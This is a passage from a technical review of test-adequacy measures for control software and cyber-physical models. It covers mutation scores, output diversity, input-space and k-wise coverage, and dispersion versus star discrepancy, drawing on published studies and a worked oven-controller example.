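Testing achieved full decision and condition coverage of the summing stage but missed 16 of its 89 seeded faults. The heating controller's test also achieved full MC/DC, the strictest of the usual code criteria, but missed 2 of 46.

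The results for the PID controller are the most useful to an engineer. The best of its 21 tests revealed 40.1% of the faults on its own, and the other 20 together added less than one percentage point. Sixteen of the tests scored between 37.7% and 38.9%. On the summing stage, no single test scored above 68.5%, but all five together reached 82.0% because they revealed partly different faults. An engineer can use figures like these to decide whether to write more tests of the same kind or try something different. Detection depended on assertions, so a low score may also mean that the assertions check too little, in which case the remedy is a better oracle.

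The PID controller's 324 mutants took 3.6 hours to simulate on a laptop. That is a modest amount of computing for a model but would be slow for hardware that has to run in real time. DUCO used the tool on many more models than these three and reported a 7.5% improvement in its suites over the first three trials.

### Faults that change nothing

Kavak and colleagues had not yet removed the equivalent mutants from these figures, so each score is a lower bound. If all 16 survivors in the summing stage were equivalent, its suite's score would be 100% instead of 82%.

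No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant in arbitrary programs, so somebody usually has to inspect the surviving mutants by hand. At DUCO, most of the equivalent mutants came from replacing a constant, replacing a comparison, or changing how a block multiplies. Simulink's Gain block, for instance, multiplies its input by a constant, either element by element or as a matrix product. When the constant is a single number, both give the same result, so switching between them produces an equivalent mutant. Kavak and colleagues added a simple filter that checks the dimensions and discards such mutants before simulation.

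They had less success with general methods. For ordinary code, testers can compile the original and the mutant with optimisation and discard the mutant if the binaries are identical. Simulink's model files do not pass through an optimising compiler, and generating C code from every mutant was slow and not fully repeatable. Another approach worked but was too slow for large models. A tool generated a broad set of inputs for the original, and the team ran each surviving mutant on all of them. If the outputs never differed from the original's, they marked the mutant as "likely equivalent". They could add any input that produced a different output to the suite as a new test.

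A fault that feedback hides, like the one in the drone's state estimator, may still show up under a stronger disturbance or in a longer run, so testers should not classify it as equivalent. The reversed integrator above would have looked harmless in a one-second test, with x at 0.94 instead of 0.97.

### Counting only faults that break a requirement

A test may reveal that a mutant differs from the original without showing that the difference matters. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, therefore count a fault only if it makes the system violate a stated requirement. For a requirement φ, a test kills a mutant when the original satisfies φ on that test and the mutant violates it. The score is

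MS_φ = |K_φ| / |N_φ|

where K_φ is the set of mutants that the suite kills in this sense and N_φ is the set that some test could kill. The score leaves out equivalent mutants, and also mutants whose effects are real but never large enough to violate φ.

Suppose the oven's requirement is that x must stay within 0.1 of the reference from the tenth second on. The one-minute test then catches the wrong sign in the error and the reversed integrator, which leaves this band after about 12 seconds. The mutant with a gain of 12 meets the requirement for every step of this size or smaller from rest, so it doesn't count toward the score for such tests. The test therefore scores two out of two. The same test on the same mutants scored one out of three with the 0.2 threshold, and would score three out of three if any difference counted as detection.

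Bartocci and colleagues compared the requirement-based score with the any-difference score on two Simulink models. The first was an automatic transmission that had to keep the car below 120 miles per hour and the engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The second was an aircraft elevator that had to settle close to the position the pilot commanded. For each model, they generated two test suites, one using evenly spread random inputs and the other using falsification, a search for inputs that make the system violate its requirement.

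| Model and suite | Any difference counts | Requirement must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, spread inputs | 100% | 53% |
| Transmission, falsification | 98% | 57% |
| Elevator, spread inputs | 89% | 47% |
| Elevator, falsification | 84% | 42% |

Under the suites, nearly every fault changed the output, but only about half broke the requirement. But using a search that was given each fault's location, Bartocci and colleagues found inputs that broke the requirement for all 47 non-equivalent faults in the transmission. Four tests were enough for those faults, and twelve were enough for all 83 in the elevator system. Nobody can run that search on unknown faults, but its results prove that better tests existed.

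Although the falsification suites were designed to violate the requirement, they did slightly worse than the spread inputs on the elevator and only slightly better on the transmission. Each model had only one requirement, so this is too little evidence to rank the two strategies. The score also excludes faults that violate only unwritten requirements. Engineers using it need a separate score for each requirement, and DUCO's engineers asked for something similar. In response, Kavak and colleagues built a prototype that traces each revealed fault to the requirement behind the test, but it supports only one format for tests and one for requirements.

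### Selecting tests for varied outputs

Formal requirements are rare in many companies, where engineers judge a controller by looking at plots of its output. They can inspect only a few tests, so each plot should have a good chance of showing something new. This is the idea behind output diversity, which scores a suite by how much its output signals differ from one another. For a suite whose tests produce the outputs s_1 to s_q, the score is

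O = Σ_i min_{j ≠ i} d(s_i, s_j)

Each output contributes its distance from its nearest neighbour, so a near-duplicate adds almost nothing.

In the vector-based form, d is the sample-by-sample distance defined earlier. Its obvious defect is that it captures differences in shape poorly. Two flat signals, one at the bottom of the range and one at the top, are as far apart as possible. A steady signal at 0.5 and one that flickers between 0.45 and 0.55 are only 0.05 apart on a range from 0 to 1, although the flicker would worry an engineer.

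The feature-based form compares the shapes of the signals instead. It replaces each signal with a list of numbers that describe how strongly it shows features such as a constant stretch, a steady rise or a sudden jump. One number is the steepest slope next to a point where the signal changes direction, which is large for a sharp spike and small for a gentle hump. The method then scales the numbers to comparable ranges and computes d between the lists.

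Matinnejad and colleagues built a test generator around this score. It starts with a small suite of simple input signals, randomly shifts the times and heights of their steps, and keeps the new suite if O increases. It adds steps only when structural coverage levels off below 100%. On 74 faulty versions of two continuous models from the car-parts supplier Delphi, suites of ten tests revealed a fault with an average probability of 0.48 in the feature-based form and 0.36 in the vector-based form. For suites of three tests, the figures were 0.33 and 0.23. Both forms beat random testing, but the difference between them in faults revealed was not statistically significant.

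### The comparison with a coverage-driven tool

Matinnejad and colleagues then compared the feature-based form of output diversity with Simulink Design Verifier, a MathWorks tool that generates tests to raise coverage. The tool cannot handle continuous blocks, so they used discrete models, with 17 faulty versions of a cruise controller and 13 of a clutch controller. Both methods had two minutes per fault and produced suites of the same size, with equally complex inputs. Because output diversity is randomized, they ran it 20 times on each fault.

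| | Coverage-driven tool | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision coverage, cruise controller | 94% | 84% |
| Average decision coverage, clutch controller | 85% | 75% |
| Faulty blocks executed | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Faults revealed at the 0.2 threshold | 1 | 21 in at least one run, 9 in every run |

On average, a run of the output diversity method revealed about 15 of the 30 faults. Six faults never changed the output under either method and may have been equivalent to the original program. The coverage-driven tool had executed 29 of the faulty blocks, so it did not fail for lack of coverage.

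The choice of detection rule explains part of the gap. Under the tool's suites, 17 of the 30 faults changed the output, but usually by a distance of little more than 0.01, and only one by more than 0.2. The coverage-driven tests would do much better if engineers had a trusted reference model and compared outputs automatically with a tight tolerance. The result therefore applies mainly to teams that judge outputs by eye.

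Matinnejad and colleagues suspect that the tool's inputs were also to blame. The tool usually changed an input in the first few steps and then held it constant. In one example, it switched a signal off after 0.01 seconds, while the output diversity test switched it off after 6 seconds. The two tests covered exactly the same branches, but their distances from the correct output were 0.01 and 0.43. This could reflect only how one commercial tool chose inputs in 2016, in which case coverage would be a better guide with a different tool.

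A 2015 study by Matinnejad and colleagues helps to separate these explanations, because its coverage-based and diversity-based methods selected from the same kind of random inputs. The researchers used three controllers written in Stateflow, Simulink's language for state machines: one for a supercharger clutch, one for stopping and restarting an engine automatically, and one for missile guidance. A Delphi engineer seeded 30 faults in each of the first two, and the researchers seeded 15 in the third. They compared six ways of selecting suites of 5 to 50 tests and repeated each selection 100 times.

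Suites of 50 tests selected for coverage visited 97% of the states and 81% of the transitions, and executed the faulty part in 73 of the 75 models. They still revealed significantly fewer faults than the three methods that used the output. The first method selected tests for vector-based output diversity. The second selected for outputs with a large total variation, Σ |s_i − s_{i−1}|, which is high when a signal oscillates. In about 97% of attempts, it revealed faults that cause oscillation, even with very small suites. The third searched for spikes and found them nearly as reliably.

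Suites selected for coverage still did better than suites selected only for varied inputs. But coverage does not measure how long anything lasts, and this mattered here as it did in the windup example. One seeded fault made the clutch controller leave a state immediately after entering it, which sent a sudden pulse of voltage to the clutch motor.

The evidence for output diversity is promising but narrow. The technique's inventors ran both studies, which covered a handful of models. The clutch controller in the 2015 study receives no feedback from the clutch, so the results may not apply to closed loops that correct their own errors. Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues later extended the comparison to two industrial models in *Test Generation and Test Prioritization for Simulink Models with Dynamic Behavior*, and again found that output diversity beat selection by decision coverage. Kavak and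 colleagues provide independent evidence that full coverage misses seeded faults in industrial models, but they did not test output diversity.

### Mode logic has the same weakness

Coverage was also an unreliable guide in Gay and colleagues' comparison of coverage-directed and random tests. The seven systems in that comparison consist mostly of discrete mode logic, such as the rules by which a flight guidance system changes modes, so continuous dynamics are not the only cause.

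The study seeded 250 faults in each system. For the four avionics systems, a model checker, which explores all the behaviour of a finite system, identified the equivalent mutants, about 2.8% on average. The same check required too much computation for the other three. For each criterion, the study reduced the generated tests to 50 different small suites that kept the same coverage. The table gives the median share of seeded faults that these suites revealed when the oracle checked only the outputs. Observable MC/DC, the study's fourth criterion, also requires a condition's effect to reach a variable the oracle checks.

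| System | MC/DC | Random, same size | Observable MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
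| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

Decision coverage did even worse on some systems. In the detailed results for the first part of the cockpit display, tests generated for decision coverage revealed 13.1% of the faults, 59.2% fewer than the 32.2% revealed by random tests. This shortfall is larger than the 40.6% given in the paper's introduction.

This happened mostly because later logic hid the faults' effects. On that display system, the MC/DC suites revealed 88.6% of the faults when the oracle checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, but only 18.6% when it checked the outputs alone. The generated tests were often only one or two steps long and left most inputs at zero or false, while the random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input.

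Observable MC/DC deals with this. In the two-line version of the cruise control, ordinary MC/DC accepts a test that presses the brake while the cruise control is off, because the value of "pedal" changes. Observable MC/DC requires "engaged" to be true during that test, so that the brake also changes "switch_off". The test would then fail if someone had typed "and" instead of "or" in the first line. On the first part of the cockpit display, this extra requirement raised the share of faults revealed from 18.6% to 90.5%.

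Tests for Observable MC/DC are harder to generate than tests for MC/DC, and some of the required paths may not exist. For the shuttle docking system, the model checker satisfied 92% of the MC/DC items but only 51% of the Observable MC/DC items. The criterion also covers only Boolean logic, so it would not have caught the badly chosen sampling period in the one-line oven controller.

The last three rows of the table show the opposite. Random tests did badly on the docking system and the infusion pump because much of these systems' behaviour occurs only after specific input sequences that random testing rarely produces. For the same reason, using coverage as a supplement to choose among random tests helped mainly on the avionics systems.

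### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

Anyone who relies on these scores assumes that a suite which reveals small artificial changes will also reveal engineers' mistakes. Gay and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeded and real faults led to similar conclusions about test suites, but their own results are less reassuring. Older versions of the two infusion pump systems contained ten real faults between them. On the manager's seeded faults, MC/DC suites had scored 31.6%, against 11.3% for random suites. On the real faults, with the same output-only oracle, a median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, against 27.3% of the random tests.

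The share of failing tests is a crude measure, because one fault that almost any test triggers can dominate it. This happened in the alarm system, which missed any alarm that occurred in its first step. But the reversal also makes sense because the seeded faults were wrong operators and variables, while most of the real ones were omissions, which tests generated from the code tend to miss. For example, the pump had no rule for simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion.

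Matinnejad and colleagues report in their later article that their output-diversity tool found three real faults in industrial Simulink models. This shows that the approach can work outside the laboratory, but not how many faults it missed.

Kavak and colleagues recommend choosing the seeded changes from the team's own bug records. They did this for their tool, DUCO, which has 28 kinds of change for Simulink and 18 for Stateflow, based on an industrial bug database. They also list projects from 2025 and 2026 that use language models to write seeded changes, which might produce more varied faults than fixed rules do.

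A team can also imitate omissions by deleting a working feature. If a controller stops its integrator while the actuator is at its limit, an engineer can remove that protection and rerun the suite. In the windup example, a suite that holds the unreachable reference for only one second would probably still pass, and the engineer would know to add a test that holds it for a minute.

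## Choosing the inputs and conditions to be covered

To look for faults that nobody has thought of, engineers need a list of everything that can vary between runs, with limits on each item. An engineer who already suspects a specific fault, such as integrator windup, can choose a test without this list. The list and its limits define a space in which each test is one point, and a suite's coverage is some measure of how well its points fill that space.

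### Listing what can vary

For a controller, the list usually contains starting states, reference signals, disturbances, plant properties and sensor errors. Here is a possible list for the oven controller with the integrator and the heating limit.

| What varies | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at the start | 0 to 2 | Users may restart a hot oven, and full power cannot take it past 2 |
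| Reference | 0 to 3 | The dial goes up to 3, although the oven cannot get there |
| Heat lost through an open door | 0 to 0.5 | Measurements on a prototype |
| Heat loss through the walls, relative to the model | 0.8 to 1.2 | Insulation differs between ovens and ages |
| Sensor offset | −0.05 to 0.05 | Tolerance on the sensor's data sheet |

The reasons matter as much as the numbers. An engineer who limited the reference to 2 because the oven never gets hotter than that would lose the simplest way to trigger windup.

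Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, derived their list of test factors from the ways in which a manoeuvre can physically fail. Their controller performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives forwards. For each physical limit, such as tyre grip, they worked out which control decision would exceed it and which condition makes that decision more likely. This gave them four factors: the weather, which sets the road's friction; the wait before the manoeuvre, which determines how settled the car is; the speed at which the controller starts to steer; and the heading at which it ends the rotation. To check the test setup, they added two factors that should make no difference, the time of day and how long the simulation continues afterwards. The grid of all combinations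 of the factors' levels has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 tests.

The controller had succeeded in 90.11% of trials under its training conditions. On the grid, it turned the car to within 10 degrees of the target in 18.7% of trials, and in 16.9% the car had also stopped spinning and sliding by the end. But two of the grid's factors are the controller's own switching thresholds, which the researchers deliberately set too early or too late. The 16.9% therefore applies only to this grid and is not an estimate of how often the trained controller would succeed on real roads. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing coverage methods in aviation measure how much of the input space the data reach, but not whether the data occur in realistic proportions.

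Physical constraints can reduce the number of combinations to test. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) study VerticalCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. They divide the difference in altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. These four variables alone have about 6.1 million combinations. When two aircraft are seconds from their closest approach, they can collide only if their altitudes are already close. Constraints like this one remove roughly 60% of the combinations. Stefani and colleagues exclude a combination only if they can prove that it is impossible or harmless, and they add a test for every remaining combination that is not yet covered.

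### Turning a signal into a few numbers

A starting temperature is one number, but a one-minute reference signal has 6,000 values at a sampling period of 0.01 seconds. Testers therefore choose the signal's value at a few instants, called control points, and use an interpolation rule to fill in the rest. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) records the range, number of control points and interpolation rule chosen for each input. The paper's satellite model has four temperature inputs with 16 control points each, and a run covers 24 hours. If the points are evenly spaced, they are 96 minutes apart, so a half-hour swing in temperature can fall between them.

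Every rule makes some signals impossible. The first three rows below assume a one-minute run with ten control points.

| Rule | What it produces | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold each value for six seconds | Sudden steps | Gradual changes, and anything shorter than six seconds |
| Draw straight lines between values | Ramps | Sudden steps |
| Draw a smooth curve that never overshoots the values | Gentle rises and falls | Sudden steps, and peaks between control points |
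| Repeat a pulse | Regular switching between two levels | Irregular sequences |
| Follow a sine wave | Regular oscillation | Sudden steps and irregular sequences |

A test that is too short can also miss faults. In the windup example, the heater sticks at full power only if the reference has stayed at 3 for more than 21 seconds, so no 20-second test can reveal this fault.

Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, measured how much the choice of input signals matters. They searched for violations of 44 requirements on benchmark models, using several signal types and four search methods, with five runs of each. One requirement concerned a steam condenser, for which earlier researchers had found a failing input that switched repeatedly between its extremes. Using pulses with three adjustable numbers, one search method found a violation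 in all five runs. Sine waves never led to a violation, and neither did signals with up to three segments, which cannot switch often enough. But for a requirement about a car's sequence of gears, pulses with three adjustable numbers never led to a violation, while straight-line signals with the same number did in every run.

Letting the search adjust more numbers per input signal does not always help. For one requirement on a line of cars following each other, the search found a violation in every run when it could adjust only the width of a pulse. With five adjustable numbers, no search method found one in more than three runs out of five. More numbers per signal give the search a larger space to cover, and it may miss violations it would have found with a simpler description. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes a compromise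 in which the search starts with constant inputs and adds control points one at a time. Each control point adds two numbers if the search may also move it in time.

Comparisons between tools also depend on this choice. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes two versions of the task in the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for such tools. In one version each team chose its own interpolation, while in the other all teams had to use evenly spaced steps.

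### How fast the space grows

Suppose the oven tests vary two signals, the reference and the heat lost through the door, with ten control points each. A test is then a list of 20 numbers, or a point in 20 dimensions. This is an ordinary size, since the benchmarks in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) have between 3 and 40 dimensions.

To measure coverage, a tester can divide each of the 20 ranges into ten equal parts, which splits the space into 10^20 cells. A million tests in a million different cells occupy

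10^6 / 10^20 = 10^−14

of them, or one cell in a hundred trillion. Even at a thousand simulations per second, one test in every cell would take about 3 billion years.

However, the tester chooses how finely to divide each range. Dividing each range into only two parts, "low" and "high", gives 2^20 (1,048,576) cells, and a million random tests would occupy about 61% of them. But "high" then covers every reference from 1.5 to 3, including some that the oven can reach and some that it cannot.

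Looking at fewer dimensions at once also raises the coverage figure. Ramezani and colleagues give an example with 500 points in three dimensions, clustered towards one side. With each dimension divided into ten parts, the points occupy 41.2% of the 1,000 cells. If the third dimension is ignored, the same points occupy 88% of 100 cells. Ramezani and colleagues prefer such views because an engineer can interpret them, but the full space can have large gaps even when a pair of dimensions is well covered.

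### Cell occupancy

A score of 10^−14 is of little use to anyone comparing suites. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, therefore take logarithms. Their score, cell occupancy, is

H = log(occupied cells) / log(all cells)

For the million oven tests, H = 6/20 = 0.30. H was designed to never fall when someone adds a test, to be quick to compute, and to stay within a convenient range in both small and large spaces. A plain share has the first two properties, so the logarithm adds only the third.

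It also makes poor coverage look respectable, as the scores for the 20-dimensional grid show.

| Occupied cells | Share of all cells | Cell occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10^−17 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−14 | 0.30 |
| 10^10 | 10^−10 | 0.50 |
| 10^19 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 10^20 | 100% | 1 |

A suite with a score of 0.95 leaves nine-tenths of the cells empty. Raising the score by another 0.05 requires ten times as many occupied cells, so doubling the size of a suite raises its score by at most 0.015. Readers used to code coverage could easily misread these scores.

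The score also does not depend on where the occupied cells are. A suite that tries every combination of the ten levels for six control points, and never changes the other fourteen, occupies a million cells and scores 0.30, the same as a million random tests spread over the whole space. The score does depend on the grid, so two suites are comparable only if both teams divided the same ranges in the same way. The million random tests would score 0.96 on the grid with two parts per range.

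### What a finer grid guarantees

Adimoolam and colleagues prove that covering cells eventually exposes certain faults. Suppose some input makes the controller violate a requirement by a margin, so that slightly different outputs would violate it too. If the outputs vary continuously with the inputs, every input close enough to this one also fails. The failing inputs therefore include a small ball in the input space, and a fine enough grid has a cell entirely inside that ball. A search that is certain to occupy new cells at regular intervals will reach that cell after finitely many runs, and any test in it fails.

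A finite number of cells can still be far too many to test. Suppose there are 20 dimensions, each range is scaled to a length of 1, and the ball has a radius of 0.1. The cell containing the ball's centre is certain to fit inside the ball if the cell's diagonal, which is √20 times its side, is no longer than the radius. The side can then be at most 0.022, which means 45 parts per dimension and about 10^33 cells. Nobody knows the radius in advance either, so a team cannot tell whether its grid is fine enough.

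Mode switches break the assumption of continuity. Suppose the oven's programmer writes one mode for references above 1 and another for references below 1, but forgets the case of exactly 1. At that reference the heater stays off and the oven stays cold, which violates the requirement by a wide margin, but at 0.999999 and 1.000001 the oven works normally. Only one reference fails, so no grid cell can fit inside the failing region, however fine the grid. Testing just below, on and just above every threshold, as Hayhurst and colleagues advise, would expose the fault. Software with mode switches therefore needs tests at and around its thresholds as well as tests spread over a grid.

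### Experiments on three automotive models

Adimoolam and colleagues built cell occupancy into a falsification tool. The tool divides the input space into boxes according to how close the tests in each box came to violating the requirement. It then places new tests in unoccupied cells, favouring boxes with many such cells and boxes with near-violations. If it still finds no violation, it searches locally around the most promising tests.

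The experiments ran the tool on models of an engine's fuel control and an automatic transmission, and on an industrial model of the air supply to a hydrogen fuel cell. Each method ran with four random seeds. For the first two models, the random method in the table picked only cells that it had not yet tested. For the fuel cell model, it picked inputs uniformly.

| Model | Seeds with a violation, new tool | Seeds with a violation, random method |
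|---|---|---|
| Fuel control | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Transmission | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fuel cell, large cells | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Fuel cell, cells one-fifth as wide | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The first two rows show that high occupancy alone is not enough. Every random test entered a new cell, so the random method raised the score as fast per test as any method could, but it found fewer violations than the new tool. The new tool's advantage came from combining coverage with information about near-violations.

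The finer grid did worse on the fuel cell, although the theorem requires small cells. Adimoolam and colleagues explain that with small cells the search spent more time close to regions it had already explored, since neighbouring cells still counted as new. Each simulation took one to two minutes, so the tool could run only a few. A grid fine enough for the guarantee may therefore guide a search poorly when it is limited to a few simulations. The sample is small, with four seeds per model. Adimoolam and colleagues also do not report the occupancy of any suite, so the experiments do not show whether a higher score goes with more faults found.

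### Covering combinations of a few factors

Testing every combination of values for 20 factors is infeasible, but testers can instead cover every combination for any two or three of them. A suite has k-wise coverage if, for every choice of k factors, each combination of their values occurs in at least one test. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) uses k-wise coverage in a framework for testing self-driving software in simulation.

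One of their studies varies three factors: two or four lanes, no other cars or five, and noon or evening light. There are eight combinations in all, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Lanes | Other cars | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Noon |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Evening |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | Evening |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Noon |

The number of tests saved by covering only pairs of values grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations but only 760 pairs of values. By Majumdar and colleagues' formula, 43 random tests cover all the pairs with at least 99% probability.

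The results for a neural network that marks the road in a camera image illustrate why pairs matter. The measure was the share of the rest of the image that the network wrongly marked as road. Each entry gives this share with no other cars, then with five.

| | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 6.0%, 5.1% | 18.9%, 22.4% |
| Four lanes | 21.0%, 20.2% | 7.1%, 7.1% |

The number of lanes and the kind of light together change the error roughly threefold. Neither factor seems to matter on its own, because the error averaged over the other factors is 13% to 14% for either number of lanes and for either kind of light. The four tests above include every combination of lanes and light, so two of them would have shown errors above 20%. But those two are also the only ones with five cars, so the engineer would need further tests to rule out the number of cars as the cause. The four tests would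 also miss a fault that needs three particular values at once, such as two lanes, five cars and noon, which they do not include.

A tester could require only that each value occur at least once. Four tests can do that for the J-turn grid of 1,152 combinations, because no factor has more than four levels. Pairwise coverage of the same grid needs at least 16 tests, because two of the factors have four levels each, which gives 16 pairs of values.

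The k-wise rule applies only to factors with a few distinct values. For continuous factors, Majumdar and colleagues limit the dispersion, the size of the largest region without a test. In one study, a pedestrian stepped into the road, and the tests varied the walking speed and the car's distance. A hundred evenly spread tests found ten collisions and a hundred random ones found seven, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence that even spreading works better. In another study, the software had to follow a car, and the tests varied five factors, including fog and the colour of the car ahead. None of the 49 tests in denser fog ended in a collision, but in 15 of them the software hardly moved the car. They caught these failures only because their oracle also required the car to travel at least five metres.

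### Inputs or states

All these scores measure how well a suite covers the inputs and conditions that a tester sets. The main alternative is to measure which states the system visits, such as the oven's temperature and the value in its integrator. Adimoolam and colleagues give two arguments for measuring inputs instead. In a large industrial model with many different components, it can be hard to get information about the state. A tool that tries to fill the state space can also waste much of its time on regions that no input can reach.

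Unreachable states also distort the coverage score. If a system can reach only a small part of the state space, its coverage stays low however many tests a team runs (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*), so a team that waits for a high score will never stop testing. Input coverage largely avoids this problem, because testers can produce every signal that their own input description allows. However, when the inputs are physical positions, some may be infeasible. For software that moves a needle, *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) addresses this by counting only the cells that the needle can occupy.

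One argument against covering inputs is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the run. With each control point's range divided into ten parts, doubling the duration of an oven test at the same spacing raises the number of control points from 20 to 40 and the number of cells from 10^20 to 10^40. The controller and plant together have only two state variables, so a grid that divides each into ten parts still has 100 cells. Corso and colleagues consider state coverage more efficient for long runs.

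Very different inputs can also produce nearly the same behaviour. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe a car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven control points set the throttle over 50 seconds, and three set the brake. With full throttle throughout, the speed peaks at 120.2 within those 20 seconds, and the test fails. With full throttle at the first three points and none at the other four, it peaks at 119.6, and the test passes. The two tests are far apart in the input space, since four of the ten numbers differ by their full range, but they are almost the same test for this requirement.

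Some differences between inputs have no effect on the verdict. The last two throttle points lie at about 42 and 50 seconds, too late to influence the first 20 seconds, which is the period the requirement covers. If each range is divided into ten parts, a tester could occupy 100 cells by changing only those two values, and all 100 tests would give the same speeds in that period.

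## Measuring how well tests fill the state space

A tool measures state coverage by recording the states that the system passes through and computing how well they fill a chosen range. For the oven with the integrator, each sample is a point with two coordinates, the temperature x and the stored value z, so a one-minute test gives 6,000 points. In the short windup test, z never rose above about 2.3 on a scale that runs to 60, so almost all of its range stayed empty, which the code coverage figure did not show.

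A tester could divide this space into a grid and count the occupied cells, as with inputs. Much of the research instead measures how the points are spread, using either dispersion or star discrepancy. These two measures can rank the same test suites differently.

### Dispersion and star discrepancy

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test point. For a space S, points p_1 to p_k and a distance d, Corso and colleagues write it as

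dispersion = max_{s ∈ S} min_i d(s, p_i)

In other words, find the state that lies farthest from every test, and measure its distance to the nearest one.

Star discrepancy compares shares. Let B be a box that contains all k points, and let J be any smaller box that starts from B's lowest corner. The star discrepancy of the point set P is the largest mismatch between J's share of the points and its share of the volume:

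D*(P, B) = max_J | (points in J) / k − vol(J) / vol(B) |

The coverage score is 1 − D*.

With a single state variable that runs from 0 to 1, star discrepancy and dispersion can be worked out by hand. Suppose four tests visit the states 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The interval from 0 to 1/8 contains a quarter of the points but only an eighth of the length, a mismatch of 0.125. The interval from 0 to just short of 3/8 contains a quarter of the points and almost three-eighths of the length, a mismatch of almost 0.125. No interval starting at 0 has a mismatch larger than 0.125, so the star discrepancy is 0.125 and the coverage is 0.875. The states farthest from any test, such as 0.25, are also 0.125 away, so the dispersion happens to be 0.125 too.

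Suppose the controller fails whenever the state lies between 0.13 and 0.23. All four tests miss this region, despite the score of 0.875. The table shows what happens when the engineer adds tests or starts again with ten.

| States visited | Coverage, 1 − D* | Dispersion | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | No |
| The same four and 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.125 | No |
| The same four and 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.125 | Yes |
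| Ten evenly spaced: 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |

Adding a test at 0.5 lowers the coverage, because an interval that ends just before 3/8 now has only a fifth of the points. Star discrepancy therefore breaks the rule that an extra test should never lower the score. The third row is a worse case, because an engineer who suspects a fault finds it by testing the suspicious region four times, yet the coverage falls by 0.3.

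Adding a test never increases dispersion, because it cannot move any state farther from its nearest test. Dispersion also limits how large a region the tests can have missed. If the dispersion is 0.05, every interval of width 0.1 contains a test, so the ten tests in the last row were certain to find this failure wherever it was.

Star discrepancy (D*) gives a much weaker guarantee. In n dimensions, an empty box can occupy up to 2^n × D* of the volume, because its share is calculated from up to 2^n boxes that start at the corner, and each can add a mismatch of up to D*. With one variable and a discrepancy of 0.125, the limit is 0.25, which equals the largest gap between the four tests. With ten variables, the factor is 1,024, so the limit is useless unless the discrepancy is below about a thousandth.

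Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and depends only on the single largest gap, which Corso and colleagues note can make it overly conservative. Star discrepancy is also hard to compute exactly, but some methods can bound it with less computation.

### The case for a geometric measure

Dang and Nahhal (2009), in *Coverage-guided test generation for continuous and hybrid systems*, measure coverage with star discrepancy. They argue that states, unlike program statements, have distances and volumes, so tests should cover the reachable states densely, without large gaps. They also argue against testing only the extremes, because the reachable set of a hybrid system often has a complicated, non-convex shape whose important parts are not at the corners.

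Three sets of 100 points in a square illustrate the measure. Two come from the Faure and Halton sequences, which are designed to spread points evenly, and have star discrepancies of 0.048 and 0.050. The third comes from an ordinary random number generator and has a discrepancy of 0.1. This ranking matches how evenly spread the sets look. On the coverage scale, however, the random set still scores 0.90 despite its visible gaps, against about 0.95 for the other two, a difference that a reader used to code coverage would hardly notice.

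The fastest exact algorithm that Dang and Nahhal cite takes time proportional to k^(1+n/2) for k points in n dimensions. For 50,000 points in ten dimensions, k^(1+n/2) is about 10^28. So they use a method by Eric Thiémard that divides B into small boxes and computes a lower and an upper bound.

For each small box b, let b− be the box from B's lowest corner to the lowest corner of b, and let b+ be the box from the same starting corner to the highest corner of b. Any box J whose far corner lies in b contains b− and fits inside b+. Its share of the points and its share of the volume must therefore both lie between those of b− and b+. With A(·) for the number of points in a box and v(·) for its share of the volume, this gives

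upper bound = max_b max{ A(b+)/k − v(b−), v(b+) − A(b−)/k }

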